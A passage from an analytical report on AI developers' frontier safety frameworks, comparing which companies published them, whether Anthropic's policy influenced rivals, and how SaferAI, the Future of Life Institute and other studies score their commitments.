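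|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | None by December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | None by December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | China | May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | None by December 2025 |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | None by December 2025 |
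| IBM | United States | May 2024 | Summary of existing practices |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | On-device AI framework |
| DeepSeek | China | No | None by June 2026 |
| Alibaba | China | No | None by June 2026 |

The entries for June 2026 come from the Future of Life Institute, and the others from METR. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the same six companies as having signed without publishing a framework. That text was revised after February 2026, so the four entries dated December 2025 probably stayed accurate for at least a few more months.

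### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a separate domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. Zhang and colleagues report that the signatories promised to assess the safety of models before releasing them and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming. They also promised to set up ways to manage security vulnerabilities and fix them quickly.

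A revised version of the Chinese commitments followed in July 2025, and five new companies signed it. It asked companies to do more to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues think may refer to catastrophic misuse. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as signatories, so Zhipu has accepted both these commitments and the Seoul ones.

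The two sets of commitments overlap on testing. The revised Chinese version also asks each company to define "realistic safety risk baselines", which resembles the Seoul requirement for thresholds. But neither Zhang and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute describes any Chinese pledge to publish a company framework or to withhold a model whose risks are too high, which were the central promises in Seoul. A company such as DeepSeek can therefore have no framework without breaking its promises, whereas Zhipu cannot.

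The closest Chinese equivalent to an RSP came from outside the large companies. In July 2025, 22 months after Anthropic's policy, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The framework, which is not one of METR's twelve, covers risks including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings that stronger protection is needed, and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, which can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model. The two organisations offered it as an example for developers to adopt.

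The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, has a similar name, but it is guidance from a standards body, so it does not count as a company's framework.

A company may test its models without publishing a framework. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of many public AI services to pass a security assessment before release, although Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mainly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophes. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capabilities but has not published the results. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

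### Companies at the frontier and companies behind it

The idea of a race to the top applies mainly to companies that compete to build the most capable models, but a count of twelve out of twenty gives Cohere the same weight as OpenAI. No list of those companies is definitive, and membership changes as models improve. A reasonable approximation is the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades as leading developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

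Five of the nine leading developers have published a framework, and all five are American. The four that have not are the three Chinese developers and Mistral. Among these nine, being American therefore matches publication exactly, a closer match than among the Seoul signatories as a whole. Signing the Seoul commitments matches publication less closely, since Zhipu and Mistral signed them but have not published one.

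OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's closest competitors, published frameworks within eight months of the first one and before the Seoul summit. Meta and xAI took more than twice as long as Google DeepMind, and published only after promising governments that they would.

The other seven companies with frameworks differ in size and business. Microsoft and Amazon are very large companies that also develop models, while NVIDIA mainly designs the chips that other developers use. Magic, NAVER, G42 and Cohere play a much smaller part in developing frontier models. Magic and NAVER published their frameworks before Meta, and the other five published within weeks of Meta, so the seven were not consistently slower than the leading developers.

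A safety framework is also less of a burden for a company well behind the frontier, at least at first. Magic, for instance, committed to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models, so it could postpone much of the work until it had such a model. For OpenAI or Google DeepMind, a threshold could affect the next release.

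## Did the first framework cause the later ones?

Anthropic's RSP probably influenced OpenAI's framework and may have influenced Google DeepMind's, but the evidence does not show that either company would have had no framework without the RSP. For most of the companies that published later, the deadline they accepted in Seoul is a better explanation.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. OpenAI's framework came out three months after the RSP, and DeepMind's five months after that.

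### Anthropic's assessment of its own policy

The claim comes from a post in which Anthropic compared its original theory of change with what had happened since. Anthropic judged two of the four parts successful. It said the RSP had pushed its staff to build better safeguards, chiefly the classifiers that block material on weapons, and that the company had met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost. It said the race to the top had also worked, citing the two frameworks, other companies' classifiers against biological weapons, and new laws that require frameworks.

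The other two parts had gone badly. The thresholds had produced little consensus about the risks, because Anthropic's models approached them without clearly crossing them. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies did not resolve this uncertainty, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

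These admissions make the post more credible, but Anthropic also used them to justify replacing its RSP with a version that promised less about what it would do alone. It blamed the failures mainly on immature science and on governments, while crediting the successes to its own policy. Its only evidence that it had influenced OpenAI and DeepMind was the order of events.

### Who else was pushing for frameworks

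Anthropic did not invent the idea. It wrote in its first RSP that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of emerging government policy and of a framework that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, dated 26 September 2023, lists five components of a good policy: limits on dangerous capabilities, protections, evaluation, a response if protections fall behind, and accountability. METR had been consulting several parties and thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong RSP within a few months.

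METR meant RSPs to appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. An RSP can suit both groups because it restricts a developer only if tests find a dangerous capability. OpenAI might have accepted such a proposal regardless of what Anthropic did. It had already worked with the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation, which tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether the model could copy itself and gather resources.

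The White House commitments of July 2023 already partly overlapped with the frameworks, since several companies promised to test their models for self-replication. OpenAI later gave these commitments as a reason for its own framework, calling the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* "one more way in which we are meeting our voluntary commitments" (OpenAI, 2023).

The British government was also working on the idea before its November summit at Bletchley Park. According to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), it began formal talks with frontier developers on 4 September, partly to identify the safety measures that each organisation should take. Christiano, the main author of the RSP idea, was joining the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce. At about the time Anthropic published its policy, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, invited developers to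 put forward plans for "responsible capability scaling". According to TechInformed, she thought such plans should become as common as smoke alarms in kitchens.

That September, Donelan also asked the companies directly for their policies in nine areas, starting with responsible capability scaling, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on 27 October. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists answers from these six companies and from Inflection.

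Two weeks later Donelan told Parliament that the government had "secured the publication of the main AI companies' safety policies", ensuring "a race to the top". She had an interest in her summit's success, just as Anthropic has an interest in its policy's success. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), the official record of the debate, also shows that the request had little force. Matt Rodda, for the Labour opposition, asked what would happen if a company stopped cooperating, and Donelan's reply named no way to compel one.

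OpenAI may also have been moving towards a framework on its own. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a new team and a planned "Risk-Informed Development Policy" as part of the company's contribution to the British summit. A companion statement dated 26 October, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), described a Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. Either company needed the board's approval to release a model above a certain level of capability, and the board had already reviewed GPT-4, which came out six months before the RSP. But the board considered only releases, whereas an RSP can also stop a company from training a more capable model.

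The Seoul commitments of May 2024 then gave sixteen companies a deadline for publishing a framework. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, UK AI Security Institute) traces many developers' agreement to publish back to those commitments.

### What each explanation predicts

All of these explanations could be partly true. METR may have inspired both Anthropic and the British government, Anthropic may have shown that a company could adopt the idea, and governments may have set the date. But the explanations lead to different expectations about who would publish, when, and in what terms.

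| Explanation | Dates | Wording | Who lags | Insiders' statements | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lead | Close rivals follow within months | Anthropic's terms or structure | Companies that compete with it least | Credit to Anthropic | OpenAI and DeepMind came first, with a similar structure but different terms. OpenAI acknowledged RSPs without calling them its reason. |
| METR's proposal | Companies that work with METR go first | METR's five components | Companies without ties to METR | Credit to METR | Anthropic credited METR. The first three frameworks all contain its components. |
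| White House commitments | The seven signatories move together | The July 2023 promises | Companies that did not sign | Mention of the commitments | OpenAI cited them, but some signatories took 17 months longer than Anthropic, and Inflection had no framework by December 2025. |
| British request | The seven companies publish by November 2023 | "Responsible capability scaling" | Companies that received no request | Mention of the summit | Six of the seven published statements on 27 October. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a framework by the end of 2023. |
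| OpenAI's own plans | Work starts before September 2023 | OpenAI's own terms | No prediction | Mention of earlier work | OpenAI already had a release board and used its own terms. It is unclear when it began drafting. |
| Seoul deadline | A cluster around February 2025 | The Seoul requirements | Companies that did not sign | Mention of the summits | Seven of the last nine frameworks appeared in February or March 2025, but eight signatories had none by that December. |

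The seven companies that answered the British request had also made the White House commitments, so all seven had received the same requests from the two governments in 2023. OpenAI had a framework by December 2023 and DeepMind by May 2024, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did not have theirs until early 2025. The requests alone therefore cannot explain why OpenAI and DeepMind had frameworks before the other three.

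Competition with Anthropic could explain it, since both companies were its close rivals. But OpenAI, at least, was already worried about the most severe risks. It had set up a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised that team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. Given those concerns, OpenAI might have taken up METR's proposal early even if Anthropic had not.

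### Signs of borrowing

METR's original August 2024 comparison of the first three frameworks found the same basic structure in all of them. Each had capability thresholds, tests to detect when a model was approaching them, stronger protection for the model's weights, safeguards on its use, and conditions for halting both deployment and development. But METR had recommended much the same structure in 2023, so the resemblance doesn't show whether OpenAI and DeepMind took the structure from Anthropic or from METR.

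Features original to Anthropic would be better evidence of borrowing. The most distinctive is its scale of AI Safety Levels, which neither OpenAI nor DeepMind adopted. OpenAI's first framework rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if every rating was high or below. DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels". Version 3.0 of its framework, the one before the current version, defined these as the levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

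A more specific similarity is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both tied tests to increases in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. According to SaferAI's *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase and OpenAI aimed to test after every twofold one. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, considered OpenAI's more frequent testing a substantial improvement. One would expect this if OpenAI had read the RSP and wanted to do better, although METR could have suggested the same measure to both companies.

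A later framework can share the first one's structure without being as strict. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described OpenAI's framework on its release as a responsible scaling policy under another name. A day later, the post's author added that the thresholds for high and critical risk seemed far too high and that this could be a fatal flaw.

OpenAI may also have influenced Anthropic. In 2023 OpenAI rated a model's CBRN risk as high if the model could help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat. By 2025 Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold had a similar test, based on whether a model could help people with an undergraduate science degree.

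### What OpenAI said about it

In a note in its statement for the British summit, OpenAI explained that it preferred the name "Preparedness Framework" to "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's capabilities can rise dramatically without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. OpenAI was therefore comparing its policy with RSPs when it chose or defended the name. But it may have added the note after October, since its companion announcement still used the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy".

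The term was also in wide use by then. In her speech opening the summit, *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan spoke of "responsible, risk-informed capability scaling", which resembles the titles of both companies' frameworks. So the note does not prove that OpenAI had Anthropic in particular in mind.

In the framework itself, published in December 2023, OpenAI more clearly acknowledged other organisations' contributions, "for example, via publishing Responsible Scaling Policies", and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. Anthropic was the only developer that had published one, so OpenAI almost certainly knew about it. That doesn't show OpenAI acted because of that policy, and the reason OpenAI gave, in the sentence before the quoted one, was its July commitments.

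Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, gave a scientific reason for the framework in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023): "We really need to have science." Neither his explanation nor the reference to the July commitments rules out Anthropic's influence, since a company has little to gain from saying publicly that it followed a competitor.

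### The February 2025 deadline

The dates of the later frameworks are much easier to explain because they fit a deadline. Nine companies published their first framework after the Seoul summit. Seven of them did so in February and March 2025, whereas an even spread from June 2024 to December 2025 would have put about one in any two-month period. METR's list then gained no new companies for the rest of the year. Steady pressure from rivals would probably have produced a few more frameworks after the summit.

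Even OpenAI, which already had a framework, published a progress report for the Paris summit. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (7 February 2025) described the company's progress on the promises it had made at Bletchley and Seoul.

Magic, a start-up, is an exception because it published its policy before promising any government that it would. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, date the policy to July 2024, seven months before Magic signed the Seoul commitments. Magic could have been following Anthropic's example, but Alaga and colleagues also credit METR with a crucial role in popularising such frameworks, and the Seoul summit had drawn attention to them two months before Magic published.

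The deadline does not rule out an indirect effect, because Anthropic may have influenced what governments asked for in Seoul. By then three companies had frameworks, and it is easier to ask sixteen companies for something that three of them already do. OpenAI said at the time that the commitments aligned "with steps we have already taken". But British officials had been interested in responsible capability scaling since at least September 2023, and they could have drawn on METR's proposal without Anthropic's version. Only evidence from the people who drafted the Seoul text could show how much the existing frameworks mattered.

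### A useful example or competitive pressure?

A framework can spread because it is a useful example, or because companies without one lose customers, staff or influence. Anthropic's idea of a race to the top depends on that competitive pressure. A useful example can also raise other companies' safety effort, even if they don't compete with the company that set it.

Anthropic turned METR's idea into a policy for a working company. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a LessWrong post, quotes a complaint by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, that people were confusing the one real RSP, Anthropic's, with some "platonic ideal" in the minds of people at ARC Evals. The real policy let executives at other companies see that a competitor's leaders had accepted limits on their future models and were still selling their current ones. Staff at those companies could also adapt an existing document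 instead of starting from nothing. In the two-developer model, this lowers *c*, the cost of extra effort, and it could help Cohere or G42 as much as OpenAI.

Competitive pressure, which is *k* in that model, requires somebody to compare the companies. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence ranked Anthropic best on responsible capability scaling in the weeks before the Bletchley summit. Alaga and colleagues argue that public grades could start a race to the top, because many AI companies want to be seen as responsible.

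OpenAI responded quickly, mentioned RSPs, and promised more frequent tests, which fits this account fairly well. But Meta waited 17 months, and Mistral still had no framework in June 2026. If they felt any pressure from Anthropic, they resisted it for a long time.

A rival's reason for publishing a framework affects what we should expect it to do in other cases. A company that copied a framework because copying was easy may not match an expensive safeguard. A company that published one for fear of losing business or staff to Anthropic would be more likely to match it.

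### Adler's objection

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks the slow spread of frameworks shows how little a race to the top can achieve. In "Don't rely on a 'race to the top'", an April 2025 post in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, he pointed out that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's. He argued that even if this was a race to the top, it was not a very fast one. Seventeen months is also the median delay for the eleven companies that followed Anthropic.

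Adler accepts that competition makes developers fix faults that annoy their customers. But he worries that any developer without good enough practices could cause a catastrophe, and that competition may improve some companies without making all of them safe enough. He therefore wants minimum standards for every frontier developer alongside any race to the top. He also acknowledges that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed that such a race would be enough.

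The delay alone does not prove that Meta would have published its first framework without Anthropic's influence, since large companies take time to change their procedures. That framework did include a promise to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company could not reduce.

Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic's, which makes Anthropic's influence harder to establish. In that time Meta answered the British government's request for its safety policies and signed the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI and DeepMind published frameworks that Meta could also have copied. Any of these could also have led Meta to publish. The delay matters for safety too, because a developer can train and release several models before it has a framework.

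### How much credit Anthropic deserves

Anthropic published the first framework, the RSP, and OpenAI almost certainly knew about it when it published its own. The RSP probably made OpenAI's framework appear sooner or made it stricter, though this is not proven. The effect may have been small. OpenAI already had a board to approve releases, it had worked with METR's parent organisation, and two governments were asking it about these risks. Without the RSP, it might well have published something similar a few months later.

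The case that Anthropic's policy influenced DeepMind is weaker. DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, the same month it promised governments at the Seoul summit that it would have one. The approaching summit explains the timing at least as well as Anthropic's policy, published eight months earlier.

The deadline explains the timing for the seven companies that published in February and March 2025, and Anthropic's contribution was probably indirect. It had helped show that a framework was practical before governments asked for one. How many of the seven would have published without Anthropic's example depends mainly on whether governments would have made the same request if they had only METR's proposal to work from.

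## How much do the frameworks bind, and have companies kept to them?

Most safety frameworks leave the hardest decisions to the company's executives, and their wording is often so loose that an outsider cannot tell whether the company has kept its promises. Anthropic and OpenAI promise considerably more than other developers, and most of the others are not catching up. When critics accused OpenAI and xAI of breaking their frameworks by releasing certain models, each company replied that the rule did not apply to the model.

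### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, for which Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. That makes 780 scores, each with a written reason. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and fall into four groups that count equally:

- *Risk identification.* The company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet, and works out how each could lead to harm.
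- *Risk analysis and evaluation.* It decides how much risk it will accept and turns that into thresholds for a model's capabilities and for the safeguards.
- *Risk treatment.* It describes the safeguards and checks that they keep working.
- *Risk governance.* It settles who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention, 25 percent on one it partly addresses, and 100 percent on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". One criterion is whether the company has stated how much harm it would tolerate. Meta scored 75 percent for listing the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm"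 without defining the phrase.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
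| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| NAVER | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |

Cohere's low score partly reflects its focus on risks to business customers. METR notes that NVIDIA's framework, too, is not solely about catastrophes.

The criterion that bears most directly on how far a framework binds a company is whether it promises to stop development when its safeguards are not good enough. No company scored above 50 percent on it, and the four that reached 50 all qualified their promises:

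- OpenAI promised to halt development at its "critical" capability level, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause training of more capable models, but used weaker language about models it had already deployed.
- Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.
- xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

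The other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. They include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42, which have halting conditions according to METR's comparison, so a company can have a written halting condition and still commit to very little.

The frameworks also leave final decisions to executives. OpenAI's leadership makes all of them, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI scored, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. The frameworks contain few numerical limits that could constrain executives. Eight companies scored 10 percent or less on numerical capability thresholds, and none set a measurable standard for the safeguards on a deployed model, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

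### The peer ceiling

No framework came close to full marks, which is unsurprising because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion and combining these scores using the usual weights. A hypothetical company that had adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median.

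| Group of criteria | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap (points) | Best single company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 | Anthropic, 49% |
| Treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 | Anthropic, 41% |
| Identification | 47% | 16% | 31 | OpenAI, 32% |
| Analysis | 39% | 17% | 22 | OpenAI, 28% |

In a race to the top, companies should soon adopt good provisions from each other's frameworks. The large governance gap suggests that they mostly have not. Anthropic scored 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions, and no other company scored above 25 percent for a similar post. OpenAI scored 90 percent for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews the evidence on a model's risks and advises the leadership. The next best score for an advisory committee was 25 percent. G42 scored 90 percent for a management committee on AI risk,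 and nine of the other eleven companies scored zero.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap may exist because companies haven't adopted established practices, and the smaller gap in analysis because the necessary methods haven't been invented. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers, audits and board committees, which an AI developer could copy without new science. Nobody yet knows how to calculate an acceptable level of risk from an AI model, so there is less to copy in analysis. If this is right, companies have copied least where copying is technically easiest. A risk committee costs little money, but it limits the freedom of the executives who would have to approve it. Customers are also unlikely to choose a model because its developer has a risk committee, so competitors are under little pressure to create their own.

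The gap overstates the lack of copying, because the best of twelve scores will nearly always be above the median, even among companies that borrow a great deal from each other. A company with the median score would gain 16 points by reaching Anthropic's level, and would still be 20 points below the ceiling, which no company has ever reached. A single set of scores also cannot show whether the gap used to be larger.

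The first three companies to publish a framework (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) average 29 percent in SaferAI's scoring, and the nine that followed average 16 percent. The later companies could read the earlier frameworks before writing their own, yet none scored as high as Anthropic or OpenAI, and only G42 and Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind. The later companies seem to have copied the form of the earlier frameworks more than the substance. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because Anthropic and OpenAI had revised their frameworks by the time SaferAI scored them, while most of the later companies were still on their first version.

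### Good practices from outside the leading developers

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta, the five that Stelling and colleagues class as leading in model capabilities. Amazon gave the best description of how it protects its models from theft, with nearly three pages that name specific encryption standards. G42 promised an annual external audit of its compliance, NVIDIA promised regular safety drills, and Microsoft went furthest on internal audit.

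Stelling and colleagues offer two readings. Leading developers may have something to learn from these companies, or companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Amazon's encryption fits the first reading better, since a company with a large cloud business has strong reasons to use it anyway. The second is more plausible for G42, because a yearly audit of a framework is a small burden for a company with no models near a threshold.

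On these 16 criteria, Anthropic does not appear to set a standard that others follow. The leading developers also had not matched the smaller companies' provisions, as we would expect them to do if they were competing to have the best framework.

### What the scores leave out

SaferAI scored documents and did not examine conduct. A company may take more or fewer precautions than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a report on a model's tests and limits) although it had promised to share its evaluation results. The scores also do not measure quality, so a company that set a capability threshold far too high could still score well for having one.

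The scores involve judgement too, and a one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is not meaningful. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Other rankings can differ sharply. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

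Several of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions of their frameworks in April 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's 2026 rewrite dropped the commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard, and it added regular Risk Reports on the company's overall risk. Anthropic would probably score lower now on stopping development and might score higher on transparency.

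### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is more recent and covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public material and a 35-question survey that five of them answered. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

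Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Sharon Li and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. Each expert graded only some domains, on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

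The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), the previous edition, from December 2025.

| Company | December 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade | Change | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | −0.01 | C+ to B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | −0.03 | C+ to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | −0.07 | C+ to C |
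| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | +0.22 | D+ to C− |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | −0.24 | D− to D− |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | −0.11 | F to D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | −0.52 | D+ to D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | −0.55 | F to F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | – | F |

The scorecard gives OpenAI a C, but the text of the same edition gives it a C+ for the same score. Its score has fallen by 0.03 points since December, which appears as a drop of a grade.

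Anthropic led in five domains, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because it tested for more kinds of risk and used a wider range of outside testers. No company, including these two, had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index, though Anthropic had run this basic test on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

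The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and two of its ten indicators for information sharing reflect its own concerns. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute's own panel graded the safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so those grades are not an independent check on SaferAI's scores.

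### Are the other companies catching up?

Meta is the only company that clearly gained on Anthropic between the two editions. It rose from sixth place to fourth. Its new score would have placed it fourth in December too, so the rise was not merely the result of xAI's fall. The reviewers credited Meta with more testing, more detailed analysis of threats, and rewards for outsiders who find catastrophic risks in its models, but criticised it for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging the company. The improvement fits a race to the top, but companies were also updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, and we cannot separate the two causes using the index.

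xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and nothing in its procedures that linked a crossed threshold to a decision about release. They also cited reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children. It did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began. If xAI felt any pressure to match Anthropic in those months, the pressure wasn't strong enough to prevent this.

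Anthropic's average lead over the seven other companies in both editions grew from 1.27 points to 1.45. The gap widened because the others' scores fell while Anthropic's hardly changed. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had already described a widening gap between companies, although it graded only seven.

Changes to the index do not explain Anthropic's wider lead. The Summer 2026 edition kept 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use, both in the domain of current harms. In an average of the letter grades for the other five domains, Anthropic's lead still grew, from about 1.3 points to 1.6. On this rougher measure, Google DeepMind as well as Meta moved slightly closer to Anthropic.

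The trend is still uncertain. The two editions are only about seven months apart, and changes as small as OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's could come from one reviewer's opinion. The reviewers may also have become stricter as models grew more dangerous, which could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ on risk assessment. The larger falls of xAI and DeepSeek are harder to explain in these ways.

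Most followers' grades did not rise, contrary to what one would expect if a race to the top were raising standards across the industry. But a wider gap does not by itself disprove crowding in, because a rival's effort could fall and still be higher than it would have been without Anthropic.

Another index ranks different companies highest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities measure how much companies disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to its 2023 level of 37. New indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14, may explain part of the fall. IBM scored highest, at 95, although it has no full safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta scored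 in the middle. A company can therefore publish a relatively strong framework and still disclose little about its training data or how people use its models.

### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what companies did after making the voluntary commitments introduced in 2023. The study covered all 16 signatories, from the seven that signed in July 2023 to Apple, which signed a year later.

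Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect unreleased model weights, for example, became three: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. They did not use leaks or press reports.

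OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher, but early signers and Forum members overlap heavily, so it is hard to tell whether signing early or being a member matters more.

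Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere. Two years after the commitments, the public therefore had no way to check one of the most important promises for most of the companies that made it. A zero does not prove that a company's security was poor, because the signatories had not promised to publish their security measures, and a company may keep them secret to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them.

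Like the research on frameworks, the study has difficulty showing what companies would have done without their commitments. OpenAI may have tested its models because it promised to, or it may have promised something it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies explain publicly which actions they took because of the commitments. Without such disclosures, a high score shows that a company's behaviour matches its promise, but not that the promise changed the behaviour.

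### Three disputed releases

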